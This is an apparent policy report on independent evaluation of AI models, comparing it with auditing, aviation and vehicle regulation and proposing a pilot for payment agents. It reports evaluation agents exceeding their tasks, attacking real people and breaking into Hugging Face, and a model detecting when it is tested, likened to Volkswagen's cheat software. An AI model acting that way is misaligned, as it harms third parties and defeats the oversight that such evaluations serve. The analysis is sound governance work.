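The best evidence for separating auditors from the companies they audit comes from pollution control. In Gujarat, India, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which some factories were randomly assigned an auditor. A central pool paid these auditors a fixed fee, and a second team rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely than those hired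 the usual way to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

The experiment changed assignment, payment and rechecking together, so it does not show that independent funding alone would be enough. The second team also had a definite quantity to recheck, the amount of soot or waste coming out of a factory. Two careful evaluators can disagree about what an AI model can do because they prompt it differently or give it different tools. Random assignment would still remove the incentive to please a client, but rechecking would work less well until evaluators agreed on more of their methods.

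An evaluator that developers don't fund needs another source of money. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, declines payment from developers for its evaluations and relies mainly on donations, but it still needs developers to give it access. Government funding has its own problem, as the worries about the White House and the American centre show. The closest equivalent to the arrangement in Gujarat would be a compulsory levy on developers, distributed by an independent body. This would require legislation and would be hard to impose on developers based entirely abroad.

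### What the Paris Call promises

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments and companies signed on 9 November 2026, includes a promise that developers will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements" (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). A company that has no arrangement with outside evaluators could plausibly claim that it is already keeping this promise.

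Elsewhere the signatories commit to follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". This commitment is stronger, but it depends on authorities having such standards. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of evaluations in a common format and to create a public repository for them, which could make it much easier for outsiders to compare models. The text gives no deadline and names nobody to pay for the repository. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French safety group CeSIA thought the Call was too weak.

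The first list of signatories had six governments and ten companies, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026). The Dutch government's list has nine governments and nine companies, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and leaving out the company Sakana AI. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta.

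Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had already signed the EU code, which specifies when a developer may skip outside evaluation. The Call's vaguer promise therefore adds little for their most capable models in Europe.

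## Which parts of the drone and vehicle programmes would work for AI assurance

Signatories of the Paris Call promised to support independent evaluation of AI models but did not settle how it should work. Transport regulators have had much longer to develop independent evaluation, and some researchers want to copy their approach in AI governance.

### Arguments for and against transport as a model

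The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has argued since 2016 for independent oversight of algorithms, including an equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents. Sean McGregor's *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) also uses aviation as its example, because the industry records its failures so that others can avoid repeating them. AI developers had no such record, so McGregor helped set up a public database of AI incidents. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung and colleagues, discusses licences for the most capable models and notes that governments already require licences in air travel.

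In *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020), Will Hunt examined the common fear that competition over AI will push companies to cut corners on safety. He found little sign of this in aviation, where manufacturers had been slow to put AI into safety-critical systems. But aircraft makers need approval for such systems and can expect to lose customers after a crash. Most AI developers face much weaker pressure of either kind.

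Guha and colleagues are more sceptical in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023), arguing that licensing and auditing may demand technical knowledge that regulators lack, and that licensing could protect the largest developers from competition. Narayanan and Kapoor raise a more basic objection in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024). A fraudulent email can read just like a genuine one, so testing only the model that wrote it will miss what makes the email harmful.

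AI differs from drones and cars in four ways that could stop the mechanisms used in the transport programmes from working for AI. General-purpose models have no defined limits on where and how they operate, and developers replace them within months. Few governments require approval before release, so regulators have little to offer in return for data. A model may also detect that it is being tested.

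### Conditional permission

Zoox sends NHTSA monthly reports of lane departures because it could not charge fares without the agency's exemption. In most countries, an AI developer can release a model without permission, so a regulator cannot make reporting a condition of release in the same way. This is probably the most serious of the four differences, because better testing methods will not remove it. AV STEP had the same weakness.

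However, many businesses that use AI do need permission. A bank needs a licence and a medical device needs approval, so their regulators can set conditions on how they use AI. A government that buys AI services can also require test access and incident reports in the contract.

Attaching the permission to a specific use also makes it easier to set operating conditions. A drone waiver can name the aircraft, the route and the maximum height. Nobody could write a similar description of a model that people use for contracts, homework and computer code, but a company that builds a product on the model can limit which tools the product uses, how much it may spend and whom it serves.

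This approach works badly for dangers that arise in almost any product that uses the model. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, limits on one bank's customer service agent would not stop people from getting that help through other products. Testing the model before release makes more sense for such dangers.

The authority must also be able to withdraw a permission. NHTSA can order every Zoox vehicle to stop, and a government with the necessary powers could make a developer switch off a model that runs on the developer's own servers. It could not recall a model once thousands of people had downloaded its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so any conditions on such a model have to come before release.

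### Shared test facilities

AI evaluators can run thousands of tests without a test track or empty airspace. NASA's traffic management trials are a better model than the FAA's pilot programmes, because NASA gave its partners common tasks and measures. If evaluators gave every agent the same tasks, tools and time, they could be more confident that differences in results came from the agents.

However, a shared facility needs good security. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone beyond their task and taken action against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened internet access and began monitoring tests in real time.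 It resumed most evaluation work about two months later. The new controls are sensible, but they may make some tests less realistic. If several countries relied on one facility, a pause like this would delay testing for all of them.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

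Carmakers have had a similar problem without any AI. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could detect a laboratory emissions test, using signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and fully ran the emission controls only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the nitrogen oxides that American rules allowed. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by measuring emissions with portable equipment while driving, and the European Union later added road tests to its approval process.

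Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Penalties for deliberate cheating would therefore not be enough. Testing in ordinary use should still work for AI. An evaluator can replay real customers' tasks, or place test tasks in a live service, then compare the results with those from the laboratory.

A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a blog post by cheema (2026), uses the term "evaluation invariance" for how far a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how awareness of being tested changed its new model's behaviour. A testing standard could require that estimate, since readers need it to judge every other result.

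### Pooled data

The federal robotaxi crash reports left out mileage, so readers could not calculate crash rates from them. Their most useful lesson for AI assurance is to record how much a system is used as well as how often it fails. Fifty reported failures of an AI agent mean little unless the reader knows whether it completed a thousand tasks or a hundred million. Reports of AI failures should also identify the model version and the tools the agent had, or researchers will mix results from different systems.

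Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. They can be frank with NASA because it does not regulate them. The FAA, which does, generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. Staff at AI companies could use a similar system to report failures and near misses, but anonymity would be harder to protect because there are only a few leading developers. A description of an unusual failure could identify the company and perhaps the team.

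### Access without publication

A company can also let an outsider examine data that it will not publish. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, did this at Anthropic from August to October 2026. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR's access included benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and time with researchers. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions.

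In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR reported that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could disclose where a redaction mattered, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

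The access was still valuable because it revealed a difference between the public and private versions of the report that nobody could have found from the public one alone. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, the company called it plausible that it had exceeded that factor. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but says it is plausible that those models had crossed an early warning threshold.

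An assessment like this is a poor basis for a standard because a second evaluator cannot repeat it. A check is needed here because METR's main analysis of benchmark scores put the acceleration at about 1.9 times, but other reasonable assumptions gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9.

Aviation regulators also keep much of a manufacturer's design data confidential, so secrecy alone does not make an assessment worthless. But the FAA can demand documents and answers to Congress, while METR depends on the company's consent, and the terms can change quickly. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, was produced under terms that let Anthropic veto publication, although the company made no redactions. Five days earlier, Anthropic had announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that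 a METR team would get employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. These terms are better, but Anthropic chose them and no law prevents it from choosing worse ones later.

Depending on a company's goodwill can affect what an evaluator writes. METR disclosed in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It stood by its conclusions and asked for clearer standards on what assessors and the public should be told.

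A regulator could appoint a second evaluator with the same access to check the first one's reasoning in private. It could also require publication after a delay. Developers replace their models so quickly that competitors should learn fairly little from year-old test results, though details of training methods may stay valuable for longer.

### Investigating incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, set out the terms in detail. They differ from those of an NTSB investigation in almost every respect:

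| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | NTSB after an air accident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision to investigate | OpenAI's invitation | Duty under federal law |
| Scope | Dates set by OpenAI; its own investigation and planned fixes excluded | Set by the board |
| Access | What OpenAI agreed to share, over six days on site | Power to inspect and subpoena; operators must preserve wreckage and recorders |
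| Publication | OpenAI could redact non-public information | Board publishes its findings and can disclose trade secrets where safety requires it |
| Funding | No payment, but about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models | Congress |
| Time to report | About six weeks after the incident | Often a year or more |

OpenAI cooperated well within these terms. When the investigators pointed out gaps, it invited them back twice and gave them more data. They eventually had more than a thousand transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They reported that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report noted otherwise.

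The scope was a bigger limitation. The Decoder reports that METR wants root-cause investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. The OpenAI investigation could not assess the fixes, so it was better suited to establishing what the agents did than whether they would do it again.

A legal duty would also change the investigators' incentives. Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders next time, and acknowledged that this affected some of their judgement calls. The NTSB has less reason to worry because it does not need a company's invitation to investigate. American law also keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which should make companies a little less afraid of what investigators will find.

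Copying the NTSB exactly would be a mistake. It relies heavily on engineers from the companies involved, so even with legal powers, an AI investigator would still depend on the developer's expertise. The NTSB is also slow, and a developer might replace its model several times during a year-long investigation. The NTSB usually publishes preliminary facts within about a month of a major accident, and an AI investigator would need to be at least as fast.

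The law would first have to specify what an AI agent's operator must log and for how long, and define what counts as an incident. Airliners must carry flight recorders, but few laws specify equivalent records for AI agents. In the investigation at OpenAI, a small fraction of the activity was missing from the data, and the investigators had so much left to read that they delegated much of it to AI agents they described as often unreliable. Aviation law's criteria for an incident are deaths, serious injuries and substantial damage to the aircraft, which would work poorly for a break-in that hurts nobody.

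### Committees and accepted standards

AI already has standards committees, and companies hold most of the seats on at least one. Experience with vehicles suggests that such committees do best when they start with vocabulary and reporting formats. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, ranks AI systems on a scale modelled partly on the SAE levels of driving automation. Like those levels, the scale helps people compare systems but cannot show that any of them is safe.

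Pass marks are harder to agree on because they require something to measure. The FAA could accept a test for flight over people because its rule expressed the limit on injury from a falling drone as a specific amount of energy. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Developers report results on alignment benchmarks, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on them. Cotra worries that talk of auditing is premature while companies make so few claims an auditor could verify. Her argument is persuasive for loss of control, but much less so for a narrow failure such as sending money to the wrong account.

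The speed of change in AI is a problem even for narrow standards. The FAA took 19 months to accept its first method for remote identification. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September, and the company released their successors about ten weeks later, on 9 November (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Even a test of the newest model may not cover the version that customers get. METR (2026) published its evaluation of Mythos 5.2 on the day of release, but its observations dated from 23 September and concerned an earlier snapshot.

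A regulator therefore cannot approve a standard for each model, but it can accept a test procedure that will also apply to later models, together with a rule for which updates require a new test. Similarly, NASA's researchers recommended continual automatic testing for drone traffic software.

### A joint pilot for AI agents that make payments

AI agents that handle payments would suit a joint pilot. Payment companies generally need a licence, and a spending limit gives the agent a clear boundary. The regulator could also offer companies flexibility in how they meet existing rules. European law, for example, generally requires a customer to prove their identity in two independent ways when paying online, which is difficult if an agent buys something while its user is asleep. In a pilot, the regulator could permit another method under strict conditions and later accept the resulting standard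 as a means of compliance.

Suppose the draft standard requires an agent to make a wrong or unauthorised payment in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks. The zero-failure formula used for vehicle mileage gives the number of clean trials needed for 95% confidence:

n = −ln(0.05) / 0.001 ≈ 3,000

A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4,740 trials. Both figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble the agent's real work, and that the agent stays the same throughout.

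If the trials last 30 weeks and the developer updates the model every ten weeks, each version gets only 1,000 trials. Passing all 3,000 then shows that the average failure rate across the three versions is below 1 in 1,000. But the final version, which customers will use, could have a failure rate of 3 in 1,000 and still have a 5% chance of passing all its trials.

Related test cases weaken the result further. Testers often write one situation, such as an invoice with a changed account number, and vary the names and amounts. An agent that handles one variation correctly will probably handle the others, so twenty variations provide much less evidence than twenty separate situations. Statisticians often allow for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the number of variations on each situation, and ρ measures how closely their results agree, from 0 (no more than chance)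 to 1 (completely). With 20 variations and a ρ of 0.5, the divisor is 10.5:

| How the testers reached 3,000 clean trials | Equivalent independent trials of the final version | Failure rate shown, at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000 separate situations, one version | 3,000 | Below 1 in 1,000 |
| 3,000 separate situations, three versions | 1,000 | Below 1 in 330 |
| 150 situations with 20 variations each, one version | 286 | Below 1 in 95 |
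| 150 situations with 20 variations each, three versions | 95 | Below 1 in 32 |

The value of 0.5 is only an illustration. Testers cannot estimate the true value from a record with no failures, because they need to see whether failures cluster. They could estimate it from an older or weaker model that made more mistakes. They should also check which companies use the same underlying model, since five agents built on one model do not provide five independent records.

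None of these figures covers fraud. A criminal who finds a message that tricks an agent will send it to every similar agent they can reach, so failures under attack do not occur at a steady random rate. The pilot would need separate tests in which skilled attackers try to steal money. The published results should include how much time and help the attackers had, as well as whether they succeeded.

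A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may also be too high, because an agent service that made a million payments a day could get almost a thousand of them wrong. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about 3 million trials without a failure, but payments are frequent enough to make this feasible in live service. The regulator could start with small, reversible payments and raise the limit as the record grows, much as the FAA did with drones.

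A public testing body should choose the tests. It could draw most of them at random from past payments, with personal details removed, so that they would be realistic and contain few clues that the model was being tested. Companies could suggest cases but would not see the final set. The testing body should also place some test payments in the live service. Companies would have to consent to this beforehand, but would not be told when the tests would happen.

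The regulator and the testing body should see every trial, and each company should see its own results after testing ends. The public should get the number of trials, situations and failures for each company and version, with a description of the failures. Details of a successful attack could stay secret until companies have fixed the weakness.

Developers, banks, merchants and consumer groups would sit on the committee that turns the results into a standard. Committee members and the testing body's staff should be able to publish dissents alongside the final report. Companies could correct factual errors in the dissents but not remove criticism. The regulator should pay for a technical adviser to the consumer groups, which would otherwise struggle to challenge the developers' engineers.

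The pilot should end after a year, or sooner if losses pass a limit set at the start. That leaves about five months to write and check the standard after the 30 weeks of trials. Before the first payment, the regulator should name the rule the results are meant to inform, and commit to publishing a decision to adopt, revise or drop the standard by the closing date. The companies' temporary permissions should expire on the same day, so that any company that wants to keep its service running has a reason to help finish the standard. But the regulator would have to be willing to let the permissions lapse if the agents had performed badly.
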